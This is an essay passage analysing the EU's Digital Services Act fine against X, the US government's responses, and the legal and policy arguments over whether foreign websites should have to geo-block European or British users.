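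In 2024 the Commission treated everything Musk controlled as one "Musk Group", including the rocket company SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant company Neuralink. X objected that these companies had nothing to do with a social network, and the final decision does not make them liable.

The DSA puts its duties on the "provider" of a service but never defines the word. X argued that the provider was the Dublin company alone, because that company ran the service in Europe and was the only addressee of the decision designating X as a very large platform. The Commission replied that a provider can be a whole economic unit. If a subsidiary merely carries out its parent's instructions, an order to the subsidiary will not change much. The Commission borrowed this approach from competition law, under which a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed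 to control it unless the parent proves otherwise.

In Musk's case, the Commission relied on his own posts as well as shareholdings. The posts included one from November 2022 that announced "Blue for $8/month" and another that suggested he was personally involved in ending free access to Twitter's data. Those two decisions led fairly directly to two of the three breaches.

In May 2025 X told the Commission that the Dublin company "will exercise exclusive decision-making authority" over X in the EU. If it does so in practice, that weakens the case for holding the parent companies liable from then on. It has little bearing on their liability for 2022 and 2023, when Musk was announcing the changes himself.

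The case against X.AI Holdings looks weakest. The company is liable for the full fine, although it became X's ultimate parent only on 28 March 2025, when the breaches had already lasted 19 months.

### The challenge in Luxembourg

Musk and his companies have brought three actions in the EU's General Court, one by the Dublin company and X Holdings together, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight arguments of X.AI Holdings. The first three are about who counts as the provider. Others concern the company's right to defend itself, the meaning of the three articles, and the calculation of the fine. The company raises free speech only in the fifth, where it argues that the Commission's reading of Article 25 goes against the DSA's aim of promoting it.

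On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to join the two cases brought by X's companies and by Musk. In the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), Brett Shumate, who heads the department's civil division, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

This is untrue of the first company on the list, X Internet Unlimited Company. Its office is in Dublin, and X describes it as the company that provides the service in Europe. The Commission could have fined it alone without raising any question about jurisdiction abroad.

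The statement is more accurate about Musk and the holding companies, whose addresses are in Delaware and California. The department's more careful argument is about them and relies on the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's debts are its own, not its shareholders'. American courts set this principle aside only in unusual cases, such as fraud.

EU competition law has been less protective of parent companies for more than fifty years. In 1972, before Britain joined the European Communities, the Court of Justice upheld a fine on the British chemicals company ICI, partly because its subsidiaries on the continent had followed its instructions on prices. But that case concerned a cartel, and no provision of the DSA expressly applies the same approach. The General Court will have to decide whether the legislators intended it to apply.

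Even an American judge might accept a narrower argument for fining Musk. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that a parent company can be directly liable for pollution from its subsidiary's factory if the parent itself ran the factory's operations, but not merely because it owns the subsidiary. The posts about checkmarks and data access suggest that Musk took part in the decisions at issue, which is a better reason to fine him than his shares in X.

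The department also says that the fine was "based on" the worldwide turnover of everything Musk controls, but the words it quotes come from a passage about the legal maximum. In that passage, the Commission notes that €120 million is below 6% of the turnover of Musk's whole economic unit and below 6% of that of X Holdings alone. The comparison with X Holdings implies that it took in at least €2 billion in 2024, so the fine would have been within the limit without counting Musk's other businesses. The wealth of those businesses did have some influence on the amount, because the Commission wanted a fine that would deter a group of that size.

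Under Article 40 of the court's statute, the United States has to show an interest in the result of the case to intervene. If admitted, it can support the outcome X wants but can't ask for a different one. The department argues that the judgment will affect other American companies. This is probably right, since the same reading of "provider" would apply to Meta or Google.

The US Justice Department is taking a fairly conventional step by asking European judges in Luxembourg to cancel the decision to fine X. Some members of Congress, by contrast, want American courts to disregard EU decisions.

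Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Asked whether the Americans had told the Commission in advance, he replied, "We do not need to be informed about anything." The General Court does not appear to have ruled on the American application by early December 2026.

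### X cooperates, quietly

X has meanwhile done much of what the Commission asked. The decision gave it 90 working days to fix the badge and submit a plan for the other two breaches. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although the board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has six months to carry it out, until about mid-January 2027.

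X also had three months to pay the fine or, if it went to court, to provide a financial guarantee instead. It met the deadline, according to media reports cited in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). The Commission would not say which option X had chosen, only that the company was "cooperating".

Alaphilippe, who runs a group that studies disinformation, thinks the Commission was too timid. It announced its first DSA fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon, and its leaders did not defend the fine in public. It also kept the decision secret, arguing in part that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026, and the Commission did so only months later. This was strange, because the text supports the Commission's claim that the case is not about censorship.

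### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The most prominent was Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA until September 2024. The others were campaigners: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

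The Americans had one good example against Breton, a letter he wrote to Musk in August 2024 to remind him of X's duties under the DSA. He sent it hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, during the American election campaign. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not agreed the letter with its president, and X broadcast the interview anyway. Breton had been out of office for 15 months by the time of the ban, so it could only punish him or warn his successors.

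Ahmed, who is British, lives in the United States as a permanent resident, so the measure put him at risk of deportation. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

A coalition of researchers then brought a broader challenge to the policy behind the bans. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the policy, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. The judge thought the coalition was likely to prove that the government was unlawfully targeting people for protected opinions and for their work on content moderation.

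The ruling is provisional, and its reasoning applies better to campaigners and researchers than to Breton, who enforced the rules as a public official. Foreigners outside the United States also have very little power to challenge a US visa refusal.

### Tariffs and steel

The United States was making trade threats over digital rules before the EU fined X. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that proposed tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. That August the United States and the EU published a joint statement that limited American tariffs on most European goods to 15%. In the statement, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telephone companies had wanted to charge services like Netflix. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

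The Commission maintained that this promise did not cover the DSA. Within days, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, so he evidently disagreed with the EU about what counted as unjustified.

In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium if it changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this blackmail. On 16 December, eleven days after the fine, the US Trade Representative's office named nine companies, including Spotify, SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, as examples of European businesses that had open access to the American market. It warned that the United States could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services if the EU continued as before.

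Tariff threats have since become slower to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. A tariff aimed at the DSA would probably now have to rely on a law such as Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires the US government to investigate the foreign practice first.

The EU has so far offered concessions on other matters and refused to bargain over the DSA itself. After the visa bans, the Commission said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if it had to. Its strongest option is a 2023 regulation against economic coercion, which lets the EU restrict a country's access to public contracts and services markets, among other things. The member states would first have to agree that coercion was taking place. The EU does not appear to have used the regulation over the DSA. In September 2026, with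 tariff talks still going on, Regnier said "nothing will change because of a DSA case".

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the threats have slowed the Commission down. It has fined no other American company under the DSA in the year since the X decision. It announced preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025 and still hadn't fined the company more than 13 months later. But the Commission took almost 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a fine against X, and 13 months against AliExpress, so the delay isn't unusual yet.

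### A website for blocked content

In February 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department was building a website, freedom.gov, where people in Europe and elsewhere could see material their governments had banned. Officials had discussed adding a VPN to make visitors appear to be in the United States. At the time the address led to little more than a holding page. The department denied having a programme specifically for getting round censorship in Europe, but said it supported tools such as VPNs.

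Such a site would not affect the fine, since the Commission did not order X to remove anything. It could affect local removal orders, like the one that made Facebook hide a comment in Austria. In the Anne Frank case, the Court of Justice accepted that a good geo-block is enough even if some people get round it. That compromise would be harder to sustain if a free government service made it easy for everybody to get round geo-blocks.

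European authorities would also have trouble acting against the site. They could hardly fine the State Department, which operates it and could claim the same kind of immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan. A court could perhaps order European internet providers to block the address, but blocking an ally's official website would be as much a diplomatic decision as a legal one.

### Does the DSA single out American companies?

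The law does not mention nationality, and its threshold of 45 million monthly users applies to companies from any country. Zalando, a German clothing retailer, has challenged its designation in court, as Amazon has. Both lost in the General Court and have appealed. The legislators did not write the law with Musk in mind, since they had finished it before he owned Twitter. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on the day he completed the purchase, as Peers (2025) points out in *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*.

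The threshold is neutral, but most of the services that meet it are American. The European Commission's list of 6 November 2026 contains 28 services, of which 19 (68%) belong to American organisations. The share is lower if one counts companies instead of services, because Google alone has five services on the list. The list also records what the Commission has done about each service.

| | Designated services | Subject to formal proceedings | Fined | Total fines |
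|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 19 | 4 | 1 (X) | €120 million |
| Other | 9 | 8 | 2 (Temu, AliExpress) | €750 million |

The Commission has opened formal proceedings over 4 of the 19 American services (Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and X), but not over any service of Google, Amazon, Apple or Microsoft. It has opened proceedings over all nine non-American services except Zalando. The two Chinese marketplaces account for 86% of the fines. Booking.com is a Dutch company with an American parent, and counting it as American would raise the American figure only to 5 out of 20.

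These figures make it very hard to argue that the Commission enforces the DSA mainly against Americans. They don't prove that the Commission treats everyone equally, because the companies may have behaved differently and three fines are a small sample. Cases against pornography sites that children can open and marketplaces full of unsafe toys are also easier than a case against a search engine.

A critic could make more of the Commission's treatment of TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. The Commission had also accused TikTok of keeping an inadequate advertising archive, but on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X, it accepted promises from TikTok and closed that part of the case without a fine. The obvious explanation is that TikTok offered to fix its archive, while X kept arguing that its own was lawful. Still, the Commission has wide discretion over which promises are good enough,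 and outsiders see little of the negotiations.

The discrimination charge is stronger against the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, than against the DSA. Five of the seven companies it covered at the end of 2025 were American, even counting Booking as European. Its first two fines were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. American officials often criticise the two laws together, which makes the DSA look more one-sided than it is.

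The totals could change quickly. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had not done enough about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not proposed an amount for any fine. But 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue is almost $10 billion, and even a tenth of that would exceed all the DSA fines so far on Chinese companies.

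## Should a foreign site have to keep Europeans out?

A foreign site that sells to Europeans or tracks them should probably have to follow EU law or keep them out. Requiring this of a site that Europeans merely visit is much harder to justify, and EU law mostly doesn't require it.

The two sides disagree about who has to act when a foreign site does not want to follow EU law. One side thinks the site must keep Europeans out. The other thinks the site can carry on as before, and that Europe, if it objects, must block the site. Few people on either side think that the EU should decide what Americans read, or that it must let in every foreign site.

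Blocking Europeans is usually a way for a foreign site to avoid EU law, not something the law requires, because a site that Europeans can't use isn't offering them a service. Ofcom, the British regulator, takes the same view. In *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025), it accepts that some foreign services will block British visitors instead of protecting them, and adds, "That is their choice." But British law applies more widely than EU law here. It can cover a forum with few British users whose operator wants none, if people in Britain can use it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. This comes close to requiring such a forum to block British users.

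### Why the site should do it

The simplest argument for requiring a foreign site to keep Europeans out is that the harm happens where the users are. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000. Ofcom (2026) says reports have linked the forum to over 130 deaths in Britain, and the location of its servers is not the most important fact about those deaths. Berman (2025), writing about American courts, argues that jurisdiction should depend on the connection between a case and a community, and that territory is a poor guide to how people now live and trade.

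Local competitors also have to obey the law. Under the British law, a small forum must assess its risk for 17 categories of illegal content and then for other illegal material. Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1* recounts that a forum for hamster owners closed rather than attempt this. If its members could move to an American forum that ignored the rules, the law would have punished a British volunteer without protecting anyone. This is a good argument for treating the two forums alike, but lighter rules for both would also do that.

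Lawyers and economists often argue that whoever can prevent a harm with the least effort and expense should have to do so. A site's owner can usually turn on a geo-block in a settings menu, whereas a government has to go through a court and then a long list of internet providers. The owner can also hide one section from Europeans and leave the rest open, while an internet provider can usually block only the whole site.

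### Why it shouldn't have to

Having no vote in Europe is a weak argument against making a site owner in Ohio block Europeans, since an American who drives in Germany has no vote there either and still has to obey the speed limit. It is a much stronger argument against a worldwide removal order, because that changes what the owner can publish for readers at home, which a geo-block doesn't do.

A small site also can't follow the laws of some 190 countries. If a lawyer charged €500 to check each country's rules, the bill would be €95,000, more than six times what the tractor forum in Ohio would lose by leaving Europe altogether. In *European Union Claims of Jurisdiction over the Internet*, the legal scholar Dan Svantesson calls this sort of problem "hyper-regulation". He defines it as a situation in which the laws that apply to someone are too complex to obey, and there is more than a theoretical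 risk that somebody will enforce at least some of them.

The second condition makes the figure of 190 less frightening, because the forum's owner has nothing to fear from most countries. But this answer is uncomfortable, because it amounts to advising him to obey only the states strong enough to hurt him. *Jurisdiction Unbound*, a 2022 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, describes how powerful countries set rules for outsiders. This can produce benefits that no treaty would, but it weakens the protection that the law of jurisdiction is supposed to give other countries. The article therefore calls for new ways to hold the rule-makers accountable.

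The owner could avoid the legal research by admitting visitors only from countries whose law he knows. This is harmless if one site does it, but if every small site did, people in Malta or Ghana would lose a large part of the web, since few owners would pay to check the law of a country that sends them 40 visitors a month. Users in developing countries already complain about sites that block them, and *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) identified 13 sites that refused connections from its test locations in Africa.

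Excluding people can also take more than turning on a setting. The suicide forum blocked British visitors in the summer of 2025, and Ofcom initially accepted this. It reopened the matter in November and later imposed the fine. Preston Byrne, the forum's lawyer, argues that the block worked, because Ofcom's investigators and the charities helping them needed a VPN to get past it (Byrne, 2026). His own letter to Ofcom weakens the claim, since it mentions a second copy of the site that his client took down only after Ofcom complained. Ofcom says registered British users could also log in without a VPN until after the fine.

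But Ofcom's demands kept growing. After the fine, it told the forum to ban British users in its terms of service as well, which the forum refused to do (Byrne, 2026). A written ban seems to add little to a working block. Muffett concludes in *Websites in Non-UK Countries should not take action to block UK citizens* that foreign sites shouldn't block anyone, because each concession invites another demand. That goes too far as a general rule, since Ofcom closed its cases against several file-sharing sites once they blocked British users.

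The last objection is that readers come to the site, not the other way round. Byrne makes this a doctrine in *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* (2025): "The law of the server is the law of the (web)site." He directs it at the DSA and the GDPR as well as British law. Taken literally, it has odd results. A Paris company could escape French law by renting a server in Virginia, and the tractor forum would fall under German law if its owner moved it to a server in Frankfurt.

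Byrne's longer version is more sensible. He writes that an American company must follow the rules of the place where it "actually operates", not those of a wider world with which it has no connection. But his client 4chan had a connection with Britain, because it promoted its British audience to advertisers.

### Kettles and magazines

Both sides compare the site to older kinds of trade. Supporters of a duty on the site point to exported goods. They argue that nobody calls it tyranny when a Korean manufacturer has to meet European safety standards for kettles sold in Lyon, even though the manufacturer has no vote in Europe either.

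The comparison works well for the commercial version of the tractor forum, with its prices in euros, but badly for the plain version, because a manufacturer decides to send its kettles to France, whereas the forum's owner has made no decision about France. Even with goods, governments don't leave everything to the seller, since customs officers can stop a dangerous kettle at the border. A state also needs a better reason to keep out a foreign magazine than to keep out a foreign kettle.

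Opponents prefer to think of a reader who travels. If a Frenchman on holiday in Ohio buys a magazine that is illegal in France, the shopkeeper doesn't have to check his passport first. This suits the plain forum, but the online reader never leaves Lyon. His computer sends a request from there, and the server sends the page back. A mail-order bookshop would be a closer match, because it can read the address on the envelope before it posts anything. (A VPN is then a forwarding address.)

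The comparison with a traveller who visits a foreign shop fails when a site uses behavioural advertising, because that involves tracking what Europeans read elsewhere. If a shop in Ohio hid a device in a French customer's bag to find out what else he read at home, it could hardly object to the French authorities investigating.

The mail-order comparison also helps with the hardest cases, sites that become popular in Europe without trying. A Brazilian bookshop doesn't become a Portuguese business by getting one order a month from Portugal, but it might with half a million orders, even if the owner never advertised there, because the owner then knows about the Portuguese customers and has chosen to keep serving them. The DSA takes roughly this approach, which makes the duty a matter of degree.

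### Positions in between

Svantesson has built a general test out of such degrees. Lawyers traditionally justify jurisdiction with a list of principles from a draft treaty that Harvard researchers published in 1935, above all territory. Svantesson (2015), in *A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction*, regards these as stand-ins for more basic questions. Unless international law obliges a state to act, he would let it exercise jurisdiction only if:

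1. there is a substantial connection between the matter and the state,
2. the state has a legitimate interest in the matter, and
3. exercising jurisdiction is reasonable, given the balance between that interest and other interests.

He deliberately leaves open whether only other states' interests count in the third step, or also those of the website and the wider world.

The plain tractor forum probably fails the first step of this test. The suicide forum easily passes the first two steps, because people in Britain have died and preventing deaths is a legitimate aim. Under the third step, Britain could demand that the forum exclude British visitors but not that it close, because American users have an interest in speech that their own law protects.

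The test can be criticised as vague. Svantesson answers that a territorial test is less precise than it looks. The search for Microsoft's emails in Dublin, for example, could plausibly count as either Irish or American. He also thinks his approach would matter in perhaps 5% of cases. These are fair defences of the theory, but they don't help a site owner who needs to know in advance whether to turn on a geo-block. Ryngaert, in *Reflections on Dan Svantesson New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction*, asks whether the test is "old wine in new bottles", and American lawyers have indeed weighed similar factors for decades.

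Svantesson's other proposal may be more useful to small sites. In *A layered approach to the extraterritoriality of data privacy laws*, he would set different thresholds for different kinds of duty, rather than one for a whole law. A ban on publishing stolen medical records could apply to almost any site that affected Europeans, while only a company that did substantial business with Europeans would have to appoint a representative. At present, the GDPR comes closer to imposing all its duties or none on any given processing. Svantesson presents the idea in a later chapter mainly as a technique for drafting laws, so legislators would probably have to adopt it.

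Once a court can order a provider to remove something, it must decide how far the order should extend. In *Speech Across Borders*, the American law professor Jennifer Daskal (2019) proposes a presumption that the order applies only in the court's own country. A court could go further if the interest at stake was strong enough and worldwide removal did not interfere with free speech, including people's right to receive information. Facebook would therefore have to hide the insult to the Austrian politician only in Austria. But Canada's worldwide order for Google to remove another company's sites could be justified if the company really was selling products based on stolen trade secrets, because such theft is widely considered wrong.

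She rejects worldwide removal as the normal rule because the country that censors most would decide what everyone could read. An exception for conflicting laws would rarely prevent this, since few laws require a company to keep a post online.

Daskal also sees a danger in local blocking, because a company may give in more easily when it has to hide something in only one country, even if the government is covering up its own abuses. The low cost of geo-blocking is a good reason to put the duty on sites, but it is therefore also a cause for concern.

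Others would scale the duties to the provider's size. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports the British government's estimates that its online safety law would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and that 80% of the 25,000 British ones had fewer than ten employees. Smith, a British internet lawyer, thinks a law designed for big social networks is unlikely to suit most of the services it covers. The DSA already exempts online platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million from many of its duties, but a small foreign platform still needs a representative.

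Size is a poor measure of harm, though, as the suicide forum shows. Toy and Gunasekara (2019) look instead at a company's link with the country. They would let people complain to their own data protection authority about foreign companies, but only in cases that pass a test of legitimacy. A sensible law would probably combine these ideas, excusing small sites from paperwork but requiring them to act when someone reports something truly dangerous.

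### If Europe has to do the blocking

If the state, rather than the site, has to keep Europeans out, the burden falls on internet providers and their customers. In the early 2000s, a German regional authority ordered providers to block foreign neo-Nazi sites. *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content* checked 27 providers and found that 12 did not block one of the sites at all. All 27 disrupted at least some email, and some of the blocks hit unrelated sites. Even on the most generous reading of the orders, only 55% of the providers complied.

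Providers have had twenty years to improve since then, but blocking under the EU's ban on Russian state media was also patchy. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) measured blocking from August 2022 to September 2023 and found it in every member state, though the amount varied by provider. Austrian providers started blocking certain sites months after German providers had.

Estimates of the harm to bystanders vary. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the IP addresses on several security blocklists hosted only one domain, so blocking them would affect no other site, though blocking the rest could.

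Mistaken blocking can also violate people's rights. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites over one page that allegedly insulted Atatürk. The applicant was a student whose unrelated academic website was blocked too. In 2020 the court ruled against Russia for blocking a news site about publishing that happened to share an IP address with a site of stories about cannabis.

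Civil liberties groups object both to making sites keep users out and to having authorities block the sites. In July 2023, after Thierry Breton suggested that authorities could ban platforms during riots, more than 60 organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, wrote to him to oppose arbitrary blocking. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, has asked for small, low-risk sites to be exempt from the Online Safety Act, because their owners were closing them or shutting out British visitors. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) criticises the fine on the suicide forum and suggests that Ofcom may be preparing for network blocking.

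These objections are consistent if they are to the rules themselves, because someone who thinks a law shouldn't restrict lawful speech doesn't have to say who should carry it out. But for rules that most people accept, such as those against child abuse images, somebody still has to do the blocking.

One advantage of state blocking is that readers can find out about it and challenge it. Under the DSA, a judge has to approve the block, other people can object, and it expires. A site can geo-block visitors without anyone's approval, and they may not learn the reason. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) compared 7,081 sites before and after the GDPR took effect and found 74 that had stopped loading normally from Europe, of which only 47 displayed an explanation.

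The two methods can come one after the other. Ofcom had prepared to ask a court to block the suicide forum, but dropped the plan in July 2026 because the forum's own block was keeping out the vast majority of British users. Search engines have removed their links to the forum, and Ofcom has told internet providers that they can include suicide material in their content filters.

### Would each side accept its own rule from others?

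A fair rule should still look fair when a less friendly government uses it. The EU's supporters can test their standards on Meduza, a Russian-language news site based in Riga. It writes for people in Russia, Russian newspapers have to obey the censorship laws it ignores, and a geo-block would cost it very little. By those standards, Russia has a far better claim over Meduza than the EU has over the tractor forum, yet no European government would tell Meduza to block Russian readers.

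Russia has no legitimate interest in suppressing accurate reports about a war, but rejecting its law for that reason makes the rule depend on whether the law is acceptable, as well as on where the users are. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, describes such a standard in Stanford CIS's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). She writes that free speech lawyers generally tolerate other countries' rules if those rules are democratically enacted, subject to court review, and within the range that human rights law allows. The DSA meets this standard much more easily than Russian war censorship does, but no court decides for the whole world which laws meet it, and Russia would find that its own law does.

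Britain has also objected to foreign demands on a British website. In March 2022 the Hong Kong police told Hong Kong Watch, a campaign group in London, to take down its website or face penalties under the territory's national security law. The British foreign secretary condemned the demand. The same week, her government introduced the Online Safety Bill, which would let a British regulator fine websites in America. The two are not equivalent, because Hong Kong wanted the site taken down everywhere, while Britain accepts a geo-block.

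The server rule also creates problems for its American supporters. PokerStars operated from the Isle of Man, but the location of its servers did not stop federal prosecutors from charging Isai Scheinberg, one of its founders, in 2011 over its games with American players. Byrne could answer that his doctrine covers only speech and so would not protect a gambling site. But it protects speech that is lawful in America, so a Russian equivalent would protect speech that is lawful in Russia, including propaganda aimed at American voters.

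Opponents of the EU's approach recommend that states leave foreign sites alone and make local companies do the blocking. A 2023 Texas bill, which did not pass, would have done this by requiring internet providers to block named websites that help women get abortion pills, including Aid Access, which a Dutch doctor founded. Many of those opponents would have hated the bill. But Europeans who want the duty to fall on sites would have to accept Texas telling Aid Access to turn Texans away.

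The easiest rule to defend is that a state can tell sites that sell to its people or track them to comply or leave, but no other state has to help enforce this. Latvia can then refuse to enforce Russia's orders to Meduza, and Ohio can refuse to enforce Europe's orders. Orders that apply worldwide are harder to defend. Stanford CIS (2018) warned that European orders of this kind would lead courts in Russia, Turkey or China to issue their own sooner.

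Even the modest rule doesn't protect readers from their own government, which can punish them for supporting a site it can't control. Russia blocked Meduza in March 2022. When many Russians kept reading it through VPNs, the authorities declared it an "undesirable organisation" in January 2023, which made it a crime for Russians to give it money.
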